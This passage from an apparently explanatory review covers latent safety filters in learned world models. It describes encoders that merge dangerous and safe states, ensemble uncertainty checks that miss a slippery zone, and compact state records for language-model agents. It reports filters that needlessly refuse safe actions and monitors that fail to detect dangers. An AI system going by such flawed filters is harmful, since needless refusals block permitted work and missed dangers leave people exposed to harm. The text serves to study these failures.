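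The refusals also affected how many goals the robot reached. The planner reached 72% of the reachable goals both without a filter and with the separate safety encoder, but 39% with its own latent state and 32% with the jointly trained one.

These numbers depend on more than which states the encoder merges. With 200 clusters instead of 100, the overlap for the planner's latent state fell to between 0.84 and 0.86, so the same encoder scores better when the clusters are finer. A filter that read the block's position directly from the simulator still refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the separate safety encoder did, so the quality of the trained classifier matters too. The study covers one maze and one world model, but it shows that adding labels to a world model's training doesn't always make the model keep the information the labels depend on.

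### Small model errors can hide a merged danger

The previous section's bounds depend on the error in predicted transitions, but a latent model can predict its own transitions perfectly and still miss a danger. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows this with a pole balanced on a cart that runs along a 4-metre track. Suppose the encoder keeps the pole's angle and how fast it changes, but drops the cart's position and speed. The latent model can still be exact, because the pole's motion in the paper's frictionless model doesn't depend on the dropped variables. In two runs with identical latent histories, the cart left the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 seconds in one and 1.8 seconds in the other. No monitor given only the latent states and control inputs can tell these runs apart.

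The paper's guarantee subtracts two margins from a filter's safety value. One covers errors in the latent model. The other, called the fiber defect, covers how much true safety varies among states that the encoder can't distinguish, and is analogous to a loss inside a block.

An experiment on 60 learned encoders measured both margins. Half of the encoders trained only to predict the latent dynamics and imitate a controller, while the other half also had to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. The average model error was 0.96 for the plain encoders and 1.29 for those that kept the position, so it slightly favoured the plain encoders even though they had the larger fiber defect. The median estimate of that defect was 0.803 for the plain encoders and 0.032 for the others, with no overlap between the groups. Safety here falls from 1 at the centre of the track to 0 at either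 end. Two situations with similar latent states can therefore differ in their distance from the centre by about 1.6 metres for a typical plain encoder, compared with about 6 centimetres for the other group.

With these estimates, the guarantee was strong enough to be useful for 29 of the 30 encoders that kept the position, but for none of the 29 plain encoders that kept the cart on the track. All the estimates come from samples, and the researchers had the cart's true position, which a robot with only a camera lacks. So the figures can be used to identify a bad encoder but not to prove that an encoder is good.

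Transition errors are a separate problem that a filter can also miss. One common check trains several predictors and treats disagreement among their predictions as a warning, as in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025). *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) added a slippery zone to the simulated car test, where the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The predictions still agreed, because the predictors had all been trained on the same data, and the car crashed.

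Cao and Bansal instead compare the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the next image. When the gap grows, their filter assumes the worst value within a wider range around the prediction. In the slippery zone, this made the filter intervene early enough to avoid the obstacle. Because the check still compares latent states, it would detect that a vase landed somewhere unexpected, but not that it broke if the encoder gave broken and intact vases the same latent state.

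### Compact states for language-model agents

As the corridor example showed, raw transcripts make poor states for a reachability penalty. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) replaces the transcript with a short record. After each step, a small Python program updates the record using the agent's last action and the new observation. A language model proposes and combines candidate programs, and the search favours those that keep the agent successful with less text to read, without changing the agent itself.

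Chittepu and colleagues tested ten families of tasks in two text-based environments, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (science experiments). The records cut the average amount of text the agent reads by up to 71% in ALFWorld and 57% in ScienceWorld. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full transcript, a difference well within the margin of error.

This is also task-driven merging, but judged by results instead of by a model. A record that omits a broken glass is good enough if the agent succeeds about as often as before. Chittepu and colleagues also consider a stricter standard, which requires the agent to choose nearly the same actions as it would with the full transcript. Even that standard doesn't measure which options the agent has lost.

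In this design, the program can't recover information it has dropped, because it never reads the old transcript again. But the program is ordinary code, so a designer can read it, notice that it keeps no record of broken or deleted things, and add one. This is much harder to do with a neural network's latent state.
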